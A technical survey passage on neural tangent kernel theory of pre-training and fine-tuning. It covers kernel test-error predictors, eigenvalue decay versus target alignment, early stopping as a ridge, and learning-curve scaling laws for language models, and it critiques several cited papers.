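Wei and colleagues next asked which formulas could predict the kernel's test error from the training set alone. They varied the sample size and the ridge for the four kernels above and a fifth from a randomly initialised ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST. For each combination they compared the true squared error with three predictions.

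Generalised cross-validation, which scales up the training error by a factor that depends on K and the ridge, did best. Over 90% of its predictions were within 0.09 of the true error, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of at most 1, and within 9% in relative terms. It was nearly perfect for large ridges and slightly off for small ones, and it mostly improved as n grew. It also worked when test error was far above training error, as is normal in fine-tuning.

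| Kernel | Cross-validation | Eigenvalues only | Length of the weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, random weights | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, pre-trained | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, pre-trained | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, pre-trained | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

The numbers are correlations between predicted and true test error. The predictor in the right-hand column is the length of the fitted weight change divided by √n, the central quantity in the bounds by Arora and colleagues. All the correlations in that column are negative, so this measure tends to be highest where the true error is lowest. On Food-101, with the best ridge at each sample size, the true error fell roughly as n^(−0.10) while the measure rose as n^0.19.

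The true weights β, which would produce the labels exactly, form a very long vector. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels (under 1%), so regression without a ridge penalty recovers the part of β that lies in the span of the training gradients. This part can't be longer than β, and its length kept growing faster than √n as Wei and colleagues added examples. They conclude that the length of β should be treated as infinite in practice, which makes any bound that contains it vacuous.

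The prediction from eigenvalues assumes that the target's coefficients are random and equally large, on average, in every direction. It has two adjustable parameters, one for signal strength and one for noise. Wei and colleagues fitted both to the true test errors, which a real forecast could not do, yet the prediction still did much worse than cross-validation on four of the five kernels.

Many older analyses of ridge regression do not apply to these kernels because they assume enough data for the sample's eigenvalues to resemble the true ones. Wei and colleagues show that, in the analyses they examined, this assumption implies that κ is below about twice the ridge, and therefore that the test error is below about four times the training error. On CIFAR-100 with the best ridge, the test error was much more than four times the training error.

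The random matrix law behind cross-validation is an assumption for such gradients. If the law holds, yᵀ(K + nδI)⁻¹y should depend on n and δ only through κ. Wei and colleagues plotted this quantity, multiplied by κ, against κ for several sample sizes. The curves nearly coincided, which supports the law but does not prove it.

### Slower eigenvalue decay but better alignment

In every comparison Wei and colleagues made, the pre-trained kernel's eigenvalues decayed more slowly than those of the kernel from the same network with random weights, so the pre-trained kernel had more directions of appreciable size. One might have expected faster decay, with pre-training compressing images into a few meaningful directions.

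Slower eigenvalue decay alone would raise the test error. The pre-trained kernels do better because more of the target lies along their eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Under the power laws introduced earlier, the eigenvalues fall as i^(−1−γ) with rank i, the target's squared coefficients vary as i^(−a), and the scaling exponent is α = γ + a. Pre-training lowers γ but raises a by more, so α increases.

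Wei and colleagues measured the two exponents with a method that avoids the small eigenvalues of a finite sample, which are unreliable. Without a ridge, κ is approximately 1 divided by the trace of K⁻¹, and it falls as n^(−1−γ). The trace divided by n therefore grows as n^γ, so γ is the slope of its plot against n on logarithmic axes. They then obtained the exponent a from how yᵀ(K + nδI)⁻¹y grows as κ shrinks.

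| Task | Weights | Eigenvalue decay γ | Alignment a | Predicted α | Measured α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | random | 0.657 | −0.462 | 0.195 | 0.166 |
| Fashion-MNIST | pre-trained | 0.353 | −0.149 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 0.535 | −0.468 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10 | pre-trained | 0.270 | −0.089 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100 | random | 0.482 | −0.466 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
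| CIFAR-100 | pre-trained | 0.257 | −0.128 | 0.128 | 0.124 |
| Food-101 | pre-trained | 0.200 | −0.113 | 0.087 | 0.099 |

(For Food-101 the table of exponents in the paper prints a measured value of 0.985. This looks like a misprint, because another of its tables gives 0.099, close to the prediction.)

On CIFAR-10, the two changes together leave the target more concentrated in the leading directions after pre-training, even though the kernel as a whole is less concentrated. Between the 10th and the 1,000th direction, the fitted eigenvalues fall by a factor of about 1,170 in the random kernel and 350 in the pre-trained one. Over the same range, the target's squared coefficients grow about 8.6-fold in the random kernel and 1.5-fold in the pre-trained one. The power in a direction is the product of its eigenvalue and squared coefficient, so it falls by a factor of 136 in the random kernel and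 230 in the pre-trained one.

Pre-training raises the measured exponent α for CIFAR-10 from 0.059 to 0.162. Halving the squared error takes 2^(1/α) times as many examples, which is about 70 times with the pre-trained kernel and over 100,000 times with the random one. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the second figure is an extrapolation and mainly shows that the random kernel's learning curve is almost flat. Even with the pre-trained kernel, doubling the data lowers the squared error by only 11%.

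The gain from pre-training depends on the task. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, the exponent rises only from 0.166 to 0.188, so halving the error takes about 40 times the data instead of 65. A random network already does fairly well on these pictures, and pre-training on ImageNet's colour photographs may help less with them.

On every task, a is negative, so the squared coefficients grow with rank, as they must if β is extremely long. Pre-training slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

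Wei and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes likely targets easy to represent and does not reduce the dimension of the data. The benefit is limited to likely targets because alignment depends on both the kernel and the task. For labels unrelated to anything in ImageNet, the same pre-trained kernel could be worse than a random one, even though its eigenvalues would not change.

The exponents describe squared error with the best ridge penalty, on datasets of tens of thousands of images. Wei and colleagues did not estimate exponents for Flowers-102 because its 2,040 images were too few. The same power laws may or may not hold from 32 to 64 examples, where a direct measurement would be much noisier.

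### How pre-training produces a better kernel

Explaining the pre-trained kernel requires a theory in which features change. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, study networks that are infinitely wide but divide the output by m instead of √m. Each hidden unit then has to move by an amount that doesn't shrink with the width, so the network learns features even in the limit. (Yang and Hu had proved that, for common activation functions and a broad family of scalings, a well-behaved infinite-width limit either learns features or follows kernel regression, but never both.)

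In this limit the hidden units become statistically independent and all follow the same random process, driven by errors that depend only on averages over the units. Fine-tuning starts from the state of the units at the end of pre-training. In two-layer networks, pre-training affects fine-tuning only through this state, but deeper networks are more complicated.

The simplest case can be solved exactly. Take a two-layer linear network and inputs with d independent coordinates of equal variance. The pre-training task is u·x and the new task is v·x, where u and v have the same length. Each hidden unit has a weight vector that starts out random. Gradient descent adds to it the training inputs, weighted by their errors. With unlimited pre-training data, these weighted inputs average out to a multiple of u, so every unit ends up with its random start plus some multiple of u. Averaging over the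 units gives the kernel

k(x, x′) = x·x′ + χ(û·x)(û·x′),

where û is u scaled to length 1. Pre-training has increased one eigenvalue from 1 to 1 + χ and left the rest alone. The size of χ depends on a setting ρ, the strength of feature learning, which determines how far the hidden units must move to fit the labels. For this network χ = √(1 + ρ²) − 1, so there is no change when ρ is zero.

Lauditi and colleagues then freeze the features and train a new output layer on n examples of the new task, which is exactly kernel regression. If c is the cosine of the angle between u and v, and always predicting zero gives an error of 1, their formula for the test error without a ridge simplifies to

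test error = (1 − n/d) × [1 − c² + c²/(1 + χn/d)²], for n below d.

The general test-error formula gives the same expression for a kernel with these eigenvalues. The first factor is the learning curve without pre-training. The bracketed factor is at most 1, so pre-training on unlimited data can't increase the error here, and it reduces the error whenever the tasks overlap at all. With d = 1,000, n = 50 and χ = 99, the error is 0.95 for unrelated tasks, 0.72 for c = 0.5 and 0.03 for identical tasks.

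Because c appears only as c², pre-training on the opposite task (v = −u) helps as much as pre-training on the task itself. A learned feature is just as useful when the new task reverses its sign. Pre-training on the opposite task does harm in the theorem by Shachaf and colleagues, where the benefit comes through the residual, because the starting prediction then has the wrong sign.

### When pre-training data are scarce

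With a finite pre-training set, the weighted inputs no longer average out to u. They also contain a random direction, call it ĝ, that depends on which examples were in the set. The kernel then becomes

k(x, x′) = x·x′ + A(û·x)(û·x′) + B(ĝ·x)(ĝ·x′) + C[(û·x)(ĝ·x′) + (ĝ·x)(û·x′)].

Only the A term is useful. The B term strengthens a meaningless direction, and the C term, which Lauditi and colleagues call crosstalk, tilts the strong direction away from u. They didn't solve for A, B and C in general, but for strong feature learning they assume a pattern taken from the extreme case. With N pre-training examples, where N < d, this pattern has a single strengthened direction whose squared cosine with u is N/d, and χ is reduced by the same factor.

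That makes the effect of limited pre-training data easy to calculate. Suppose the new task is identical to the old one, with d = 1,000, n = 50 and χ = 99 as before. Pre-training on unlimited data gives a test error of 0.03. With 900 pre-training examples the error is 0.12, and with 300 it is 0.71, not far below the 0.95 without pre-training. The error rises because, with less pre-training data, the strengthened direction is both less accurate and weaker.

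Under this pattern, pre-training never does harm. It can in the general formula, but for identical tasks and positive A and B, this requires unusually strong crosstalk, with C² greater than AB. Lauditi and colleagues also plot a case in which the new task overlaps slightly with the random direction. In that case, pre-training raises the test error when there are many examples of the new task, because a network without pre-training would have learned the task well from that many examples.

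### When pre-training learns its task too strongly

If feature learning is extremely strong, or equivalently the initial weights are tiny, the random initialisation becomes negligible. Every hidden unit's weight vector is then a multiple of the same vector. The kernel therefore loses its x·x′ term, and with it the ability to learn anything outside that vector's direction.

With unlimited pre-training data, the direction is u, and the test error on the new task is 1 − c² for any number of examples. The table compares this with weaker feature learning when c = 0.8 and d = 1,000. The last column omits the small error from estimating a single coefficient.

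| n | No pre-training | Strong feature learning (χ = 99) | Extreme feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 640 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

With 20 examples, the extreme kernel is the best of the three because it gives no weight to directions that could not be learned from 20 examples anyway. Beyond 640 examples, it is worse than no pre-training. Shachaf and colleagues found the same limit when they froze the first layer of a deep linear network.

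The results in the middle column assume an exact fit to the training data. The directions that pre-training did not strengthen still have eigenvalue 1, but they train 100 times as slowly as the strong one. Stopping early or adding a ridge penalty would leave them mostly unlearned and move the results towards the last column. A kernel that specialises heavily in the pre-training task can therefore worsen results well before its other eigenvalues reach zero.

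When pre-training data are also scarce, the network can't fully learn even a fine-tuning task identical to the pre-training task. The squared cosine between the single direction and u is N/d, where N is the number of pre-training examples and d is the number of dimensions. With 300 examples in 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.3, so the error stays at about 0.7.

### From linear networks to real images

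Lauditi and colleagues tested these conclusions on ReLU networks. They pre-trained a two-layer network to tell CIFAR-10's airplanes from cars, then used the resulting kernel to tell airplanes from trucks. Stronger feature learning in pre-training gave a lower test loss when there were few training images for the second task. This advantage shrank as they added more images and eventually disappeared.

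In another experiment, the network could change its features during both pre-training and fine-tuning. Pre-training on 10,000 images of cars and birds lowered the test loss after training on 200 images of ships and trucks, at every strength of feature learning tested. The infinite-width theory closely matched real networks with 20,000 hidden units.

The order of tasks can matter too. Pre-training on a linear function of the inputs helped a network learn the square of that function. Pre-training on a polynomial of degree five did not help it learn one of degree two, even though the two polynomials depended on similar directions (cosine 0.8). Lauditi and colleagues think the harder task left the network with rapidly varying features that the easier one didn't need.

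The exact formulas assume linear networks and evenly distributed inputs, a limitation Lauditi and colleagues acknowledge. In the linear model, pre-training makes the eigenvalues more unequal, whereas Wei and colleagues found that pre-training on ImageNet made them decay more slowly. This discrepancy probably comes from the different starting points. Evenly distributed inputs give a random network equal eigenvalues, so strengthening any direction can only make them less equal. Real photographs give a random network a few dominant eigenvalues and a long tail, and learning ImageNet's 1,000 classes may strengthen many directions in that tail. Nobody has yet derived the measured values of γ and a from a theory of pre-training.

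### Newer evidence from 2025 and 2026

*More Than a Toy* is still a standard reference for this question. In late 2026, Shin and colleagues cited it as the evidence that the kernel approximation works at pre-trained weights for images. More recent experiments on how training changes the kernel mostly cover a single task.

*Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability* (2025) compares networks trained from the same initial weights to about the same training loss with different step sizes. Larger steps increased the alignment between kernel and labels more. The labels shifted towards the leading eigenvectors, while the relative sizes of the eigenvalues hardly changed. The increase and the shift also appeared in a small vision transformer, an image classifier with the architecture that most language models use. This agrees with Wei and colleagues that alignment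 matters more than eigenvalue decay. It also suggests that two pre-trained networks with the same training loss can have kernels of different quality.

*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) compares kernels before and after training for predicting a critical temperature in materials science. The two errors reported for kernel regression were 2.24 and 7.61 kelvin with the trained network's kernel, and 21.7 and 31.9 kelvin with the kernel at random weights. The network had trained on the same quantity that the kernel then predicted. The comparison therefore shows that training adds information about its task to the kernel, but it doesn't show how well that kernel would predict some other property.

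Most of the change may happen early in training. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel of a vision transformer over 800 passes through the training data. The kernel changed sharply during the first 50 passes and looked almost constant from about the 219th. If this is typical, the kernel has almost stopped changing by the end of a long pre-training run. However, the measurement covered only ten images, and a kernel that has stabilised on one task may start to change again when the network is trained on different labels.

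For language models, *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that regression with the pre-trained kernel reached 90% of fine-tuning's accuracy on financial, legal and psychological tasks. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes predicting fine-tuning performance from the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, after adding a ridge to both. That ratio is a sensible guide to how evenly the training error will fall, but using it to predict test error requires more caution. It does not depend on the labels, and eigenvalues without labels were an unreliable predictor for Wei and colleagues' image networks.

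## Predicting how many examples a language model needs

The eigenvalues of a pre-trained kernel don't depend on the labels, so if they determined how fast test error falls, we could use them to forecast how many labelled examples a task needs before labelling any. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, derive such a forecast for transformers and test it on six language tasks. Their theory covers training that stops early, because people usually fine-tune language models for only two to five epochs (passes through the training set).

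### Early stopping works like a ridge

Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, training for a time t learns a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of the residual, and ridge regression learns λ/(λ + δ). The threshold between learned and unlearned directions is near 1/t for early stopping and at δ for the ridge, so the two roughly match when

δ = 1/t.

Longer training therefore corresponds to a weaker ridge. Sun and Raskutti set the ridge equal to the training time instead of its inverse, which appears to be a mistake. In the example of two film reviews with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, a model stopped at t = 2 learns 95% of the first pattern and 63% of the second. With the matching ridge of 0.5, it learns 75% and 50%.

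Early stopping and ridge regression also have similar errors. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that, for linear regression, the expected error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge weights. This holds at every stopping time and for any inputs.

### Bias, variance and kernel drift

One part of an early-stopped model's error falls with training time, and another part rises. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, worked out how these two parts balance for a fixed kernel. The outline below simplifies their constants and averages the loss over the examples, so the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n.

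The falling part is the squared bias, which comes from what the model has not yet learned. Suppose a weight change of length C would produce the residual exactly, apart from noise, and let cᵢ be its component along direction i. At time t the squared bias is

Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ² exp(−2λᵢt).

For a given t, the factor λ exp(−2λt) is largest at λ = 1/(2t), where it equals 1/(2et). The squared bias is therefore at most C²/(2et).

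The rising part is the variance, which comes from fitting noise in the labels. With noise variance σ², it is at most

(σ²/n) Σᵢ min(1, λᵢt).

The sum is roughly the number of directions whose eigenvalues exceed 1/t. It is also at most t times the sum of the eigenvalues, so if the eigenvalues have a finite sum, the variance grows no faster than t/n. Balancing this bound against a bias of order 1/t gives a stopping time proportional to √n and an error of order n^(−1/2).

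Faster eigenvalue decay gives a better rate. Suppose the kth eigenvalue falls as k^(−2β), where β is now a decay exponent and no longer the weight change of the earlier formulas. About t^(1/(2β)) eigenvalues then exceed 1/t. The variance is of order t^(1/(2β))/n, and the balance gives

error above the noise floor ∝ n^(−2β/(2β+1)).

The sum of the eigenvalues is finite only if β exceeds 1/2. At β = 1/2 the exponent is 1/2, which matches the general rate, and it approaches 1 as β grows. Raskutti and colleagues tested the case β = 1 in simulations with 10 to 300 examples, with 10,000 repetitions at each size. The error fell as n^(−2/3), as predicted.

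A real network's kernel also changes during training, which adds a third part to the error. Sun and Raskutti (2024), in *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping*, derived it for a related problem. They removed an input variable from a trained network's data and continued training from the existing weights to see how much the variable had mattered. At each step, the real network differs from the fixed-kernel calculation by an amount proportional to

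(current kernel − fixed kernel) × (labels − current outputs).

Later training partly shrinks each of these errors, and the drift term is the squared size of the sum of what remains. The bound on this term never decreases as training continues, so drift is another reason to stop early.

Some of this drift may be harmless. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* reports that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but stays nearly proportional to its starting value. If it were exactly proportional, the network would follow the same path as it would with a fixed kernel, but at a different speed. The drift term would include this difference in speed as error, even though adjusting the stopping time would remove it.

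### Why a few epochs may be enough

Sun and Raskutti use this balance to explain why fine-tuning needs few epochs. Pre-training puts the model close to the target, so C is small and the best stopping time comes early. The drift bound makes that time earlier still.

This is a reasonable account of why pre-training shortens training, but it does not predict two to five epochs in particular. In the theory, training time is the step size times the number of steps, and the number of steps in an epoch depends on the size of the dataset. With eight examples per step, an epoch takes four steps on 32 film reviews and 450,000 on the 3.6 million training examples of Amazon Reviews, one of the six tasks. At the general rate, the best training time grows as √n while the steps in an epoch grow as n, so the best number of epochs should fall as 1/√n, which means a tenth as many epochs for a hundred times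 as much data.

The best stopping time also depends on quantities that nobody knows in practice, such as C and the drift. In their experiments, Sun and Raskutti stop when the loss on held-out examples no longer improves. Raskutti and colleagues found that their rule, which needs only the eigenvalues and an estimate of the noise, beat holding out half the data once n exceeded about 50, but the target in that simulation was known to suit the kernel.

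### What the transformer theorem assumes

Sun and Raskutti prove that a fine-tuned transformer stopped at the best time has, with high probability, an error of at most order n^(−1/2). A second version of the theorem covers a pre-trained network with a new, randomly initialised output layer. Both versions apply to squared error and to networks without positional encoding, the component that gives a transformer the order of the words. The networks also divide attention scores by the layer's dimension instead of the usual square root of the dimension.

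The proof is most restrictive about pre-training, which it assumes starts from random Gaussian weights. The proof then shows that, in a network of width m, the weights end up within order 1/√m of where they began, so the kernel is nearly the same before and after pre-training. Known results about random networks therefore carry over to the pre-trained one, but the small change in weights also rules out substantial feature learning. The same restriction prevents transfer through the kernel in Yang and Hu's analysis. Image networks clearly violate it, since Wei and colleagues found that pre-training changed both the eigenvalues and their alignment with the target.

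The theorem also requires the network to be wide enough for each sample size n, but does not specify how wide. It therefore does not guarantee that a fixed-width network's error will keep falling at this rate as n grows.

### Six tasks on GPT-Neo

The experiments used GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters. For each task, Sun and Raskutti drew 100 examples, computed the kernel at the pre-trained weights, and fitted a straight line to its eigenvalues on logarithmic axes. The slope of the line is −2β.

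Three of the tasks involve classifying whether an Amazon review is favourable, whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). The other three (SemRel, STS-12 and STS-B) involve scoring how related or similar two sentences are. The last three columns below are calculated from β and the rate formula.

| Task | β | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error | Error left after ten times the data |
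|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Reviews | 0.62 | 0.55 | 3.5 times | 28% |
| MRPC | 0.55 | 0.52 | 3.8 times | 30% |
| RTE | 0.51 | 0.50 | 3.9 times | 31% |
| SemRel | 0.60 | 0.55 | 3.6 times | 28% |
| STS-12 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 3.6 times | 29% |
| STS-B | 0.54 | 0.52 | 3.8 times | 30% |

They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of different sizes, with three random runs for each. On Amazon Reviews, the model came close to its best accuracy with fewer than 500 examples. It improved more slowly on MRPC and most slowly on RTE, where it also ended with the lowest accuracy. Among the scoring tasks, it did best on SemRel and worst on STS-B. In both groups, the results follow the order of β.

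This evidence is weaker than it may appear. If β were irrelevant, the order would still match in both groups by chance one time in 36. The difference in β between SemRel and STS-12 is also smaller than the reported uncertainty in SemRel's β (about 0.04).

The larger problem is that the predicted differences are small. If Amazon Reviews and RTE started from the same error, ten times the data would leave 28% of that error on one task and 31% on the other. This can't explain why performance on one task has nearly levelled off at 500 examples while the other is still improving slowly. Something else must cause most of the observed difference, such as the size of the residual, the noise in the labels, or how well the target aligns with the kernel.

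### Why eigenvalue decay is not enough

If someone replaced the labels on the Amazon reviews with coin flips, β would still be 0.62 and the task would be impossible.

The formula appears to need no information about the target because it assumes that C is finite. In the earlier power-law notation, where the target's squared coefficients vary with rank i as i^(−a), C is finite only if a is above 1. In the image kernels of Wei and colleagues, a was always negative. With a = 0 and β = 0.55, the exponent would be about 0.1, so halving the error would take roughly a thousand times the data instead of 3.8 times.

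Their CIFAR-10 kernels show how misleading the decay can be. Converted to the present notation, β was 0.77 for the network with random weights and 0.64 after pre-training. By the formula, the random network should learn faster, with an exponent of 0.61 against 0.56. The measured exponents were 0.06 for the random network and 0.16 for the pre-trained one. The rule picks the wrong network, and it overestimates the speed of both. (The comparison is slightly loose, because the formula assumes noisy labels and CIFAR-10 has few errors.)

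Sun and Raskutti describe the decay rate as an informative measure of how well a task suits a model. It might work as a rough guide for comparing similar tasks on one model, if alignment varies with it. Their results on six tasks are consistent with that but don't show that decay is the cause. The estimate of β is also unreliable, because most points on the fitted line are small eigenvalues, which are hard to estimate from 100 examples. A better test would also measure alignment, using the labels of the same 100 examples.

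### Learning curves measured on thirty language models

Another approach is to fine-tune models on many sample sizes and look for a formula that fits the results. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, did this for 30 models with about 100 million to 7 billion parameters. The tasks were following varied instructions (FLAN), translating English into Chinese (WMT19), and writing headlines for news stories (Gigaword). Sample sizes ran from 200 to 1,638,400, doubling each time. They searched for good training settings, stopped training early, and averaged three runs at each size. The study took about 20,000 hours of GPU time.

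The table gives some of their test losses, measured as cross-entropy per token (a word or part of a word). After the first row, each step down is a sixteenfold increase in data.

| n | GPT-2, FLAN | OPT-6.7B, FLAN | GPT-2, WMT19 | Phi-2, WMT19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.86 | 4.44 | 3.40 | 1.86 |
| 200 | 4.39 | 2.02 | 3.08 | 2.27 |
| 3,200 | 3.89 | 1.92 | 2.76 | 1.80 |
| 51,200 | 2.99 | 1.81 | 1.71 | 1.26 |
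| 819,200 | 1.98 | 1.72 | 1.02 | 0.86 |

Beyond 200 examples, GPT-2's loss on FLAN falls by 11%, then 23%, then 34%. Extra data helps more as the dataset grows, at least in this range. Lin and colleagues call the slow early part of the decline the pre-power phase and the steeper later part the power phase.

The usual scaling law can't produce this shape. With s for the exponent and B, E and q for other positive constants fitted to each model and task, it is

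loss = (B/n^s + E)^q.

On logarithmic axes, this curve can only become less steep as n grows. Lin and colleagues therefore proposed the rectified scaling law,

loss = B/(P + n^s) + E.

Here E is the loss with unlimited data, and P is a constant called the pre-learned data size. While n^s is much smaller than P, adding examples hardly changes the denominator, so the curve is nearly flat. It is steepest when n^s equals √(P² + BP/E), then flattens again as the loss approaches E.

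Both laws have four adjustable constants, but the rectified one fits much better. Its root-mean-square error on a logarithmic scale averaged 0.007, or about 0.7% of the loss, compared with 0.036 for the usual law. The advantage comes from the models with a slow phase. For OPT-6.7B on FLAN, where each sixteenfold increase in examples lowers the loss by 5% or 6%, the two laws fit almost equally well (0.0025 and 0.0026).

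A good fit does not establish what P means. Lin and colleagues interpret it as the amount of relevant data the model has in effect already seen, and they also observe that stronger models leave the slow phase sooner. But a larger P makes the slow phase longer if the other constants are fixed, so a stronger model must either have a smaller P, which contradicts the interpretation, or differ in the other constants as well. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the mechanism behind the slow phase, or why nearly all their models entered the power phase once the loss fell below about 2.2.

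The constant E matters for small tasks too. After fine-tuning on 32 examples, RoBERTa mislabelled 7.3% of film reviews. If this error fell towards zero as n^(−1/2), 3,200 examples would reduce it to 0.7%. Fine-tuning on the full training set, which is larger still, reduced it only to 5.0%. The error at 32 examples was already close to its floor, so the exponent has little effect on how much more data would reduce it.

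### Below 200 examples, and forecasts from small samples

Much of the improvement can come before the measured curve begins. OPT-6.7B's loss on FLAN more than halved over the first 200 examples, and this drop was 88% of the total improvement from 1.6 million examples. Part of it may come from learning the format of the answers. The loss wasn't measured between 0 and 200 examples, so the data don't show how it changes over the few dozen examples that fine-tuning often uses.

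Fine-tuning on a small number of examples can also make a model worse. On translation, 200 examples raised Phi-2's loss from 1.86 to 2.27, and it took about 3,200 to improve on the original model. Three other models also got worse before they got better. In early-stopping theory, a model stopped at the best time can't be worse than the original, because stopping at time zero leaves it unchanged. So these runs must have trained too long or taken steps that were too large, or the held-out loss was a poor guide to when to stop.

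Forecasting a long learning curve from its early part is difficult because different models' curves can cross. With 12,800 FLAN examples, Cerebras-GPT-256M had a loss of 2.90 and LaMini-GPT-124M had a loss of 3.42. With 1.6 million examples, the larger model's loss was 1.88 and the smaller model's was 1.74.

Lin and colleagues tried to use only 1/512 of the data to predict which models would do best with all of it. Fitting the rectified law gave an average correlation of 0.59 between predicted and actual performance. A simpler method, which discards the smallest samples once they depart from a straight line on logarithmic axes and then extends the line, reached 0.66. Lin and colleagues note that this method works less well when all the available sample sizes are still in the slow phase, which is usual for someone with little data.

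### Putting the kernel into the scaling law

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LENSLLM*, replace the constant P with a quantity from NTK theory. Their law is

loss = B/(F + n^s) + E, with F = ‖exp(−ηKt)(f0(X) − y)‖².

F is the sum of squared training errors that kernel regression would leave after t steps of size η. They tested the law on 14 models and the same range of sample sizes, using FLAN, Gigaword and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its root-mean-square error in predicting test loss was between 0.017 and 0.036, compared with 0.087 to 0.150 for the rectified law. (These errors aren't comparable with the 0.007 that Lin and colleagues report, which measures how well a curve fits data already used to fit it.)

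Zeng and colleagues fit t to the measured losses along with B, E and s, so this is not a prediction from kernel theory. With the kernel matrix and residual fixed, changing t can move F anywhere between its starting value and zero, so fitting t is the same as fitting P with an upper limit. The improvement must come from letting the kernel and residual change with the sample, or from differences in the fitting procedure.

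The position of F in the formula is also odd, because a larger F lowers the predicted test loss when the other constants are fixed. F is larger when the model's pre-trained outputs are further from the labels, and in the kernel theory this larger residual raises the test loss. The fitted value of B can compensate for this, which is another sign that the kernel term does not determine the prediction.

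Zeng and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation of the slow phase, based on an upper bound of the form

test loss ≤ (1 + ε) × training loss + a constant × n^(−b) + a term of order n^(−3/4).

They attribute the slow phase to the n^(−3/4) term and the power phase to the n^(−b) term. But a sum of falling powers, like the older scaling law, can only become less steep on logarithmic axes. The term with the larger exponent matters most at small n, so the sum falls fastest at the start. An upper bound also need not have the same shape as the real curve.

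The new law is only modestly better than the rectified law for choosing between models. Its correlation with actual performance was 0.78 on FLAN, 0.83 on Wikitext and 0.86 on Gigaword, each 0.02 or 0.03 higher than the rectified law's. The method used up to 88.5% less computation than fully fine-tuning every candidate, which is useful whether or not the kernel explains the curve.

### Can kernel regression produce a slow start?

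Kernel theory allows a slow early phase without an added constant. For a kernel with d equal eigenvalues, no noise and no ridge, the test error after n training examples is 1 − n/d. Doubling n from 1% to 2% of d lowers the error by about 1%, while doubling it from a quarter to a half of d lowers the error by a third. The error generally falls slowly until n is comparable to the number of directions the target occupies, as with the quadratic target of Bordelon and colleagues.

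On this account, a model's slow phase is long when its target is spread over many of the kernel's weak directions, and better alignment between the kernel and the target would shorten it. This fits the finding that stronger models leave the slow phase sooner. It is only a possible explanation, because neither Lin nor Zeng and their colleagues measured how the target was distributed across the kernel's directions.

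To predict the sample size at which the learning curve steepens, researchers would have to start with the kernel at the pre-trained weights, estimate its alignment with the task from a small labelled sample, and give the figure before anyone fine-tuned on larger sets. They would also need to adapt the formulas to cross-entropy. Even then, the formulas would apply only if the kernel stayed nearly fixed over the whole range of sample sizes, up to hundreds of thousands of examples.

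## When fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression

A forecast based on the kernel at the pre-trained weights assumes that training follows that kernel. Malladi and colleagues split this assumption into two conditions and tested both on a language model. Other researchers have since tried to enforce the conditions with a penalty and to check them on an eight-billion-parameter model.

### Linearisation and fixed features

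Under linearisation, each training step changes the output for any input x by about g(x)·(change in weights), where g(x) is the gradient just before the step. With fixed features, g(x) stays close to its value at the pre-trained weights θ0 throughout training. When both conditions hold, fine-tuning is kernel regression, because a step on example x′ always changes the output for x in proportion to k(x, x′).

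Any smooth network satisfies linearisation if the steps are small enough, so in this form fixed features is the harder condition to meet. In their experiments, Malladi and colleagues test linearisation more strictly. They insert the fine-tuned weights into the Taylor expansion around θ0 and compare the result with the real network, which includes errors from the whole run.

A simpler but weaker test is to compare the accuracy of kernel regression with that of fine-tuning. The two should be close if both conditions hold, but they can also be close when the conditions fail. Kernel regression keeps the network's weights fixed, so good accuracy shows only that the pre-trained gradients contain enough information for the task. Fine-tuning may reach the same accuracy by changing those gradients.

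On AG News, where the task is to classify news stories by topic, kernel regression got about 82% right with 16 examples per class, and fine-tuning got 84%. But when Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned with Adam, the linearised model failed their test on every training sample. They suggest that a very small step size would also have solved the task, but the search for the best settings picked a larger one, which took training out of the kernel regime.

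### Why a suitable prompt can keep training linear

The infinite-width theorems for randomly initialised networks do not cover pre-trained weights. Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning a wide network can still meet both conditions because the model has little left to learn.

Adding a prompt such as "It was" and a blank turns classification into a fill-in-the-blank problem like those RoBERTa was pre-trained on. In the theorem, a task is natural if, for every example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output tends to zero as the pre-trained network gets wider. In other words, an infinitely wide pre-trained model would solve the task perfectly before any fine-tuning. The theorem also assumes that the network's outputs change during training and don't grow without limit as width increases. Its framework covers most architectures, including transformers. Under these assumptions,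 prompt-based fine-tuning satisfies linearisation and fixed features in the infinite-width limit.

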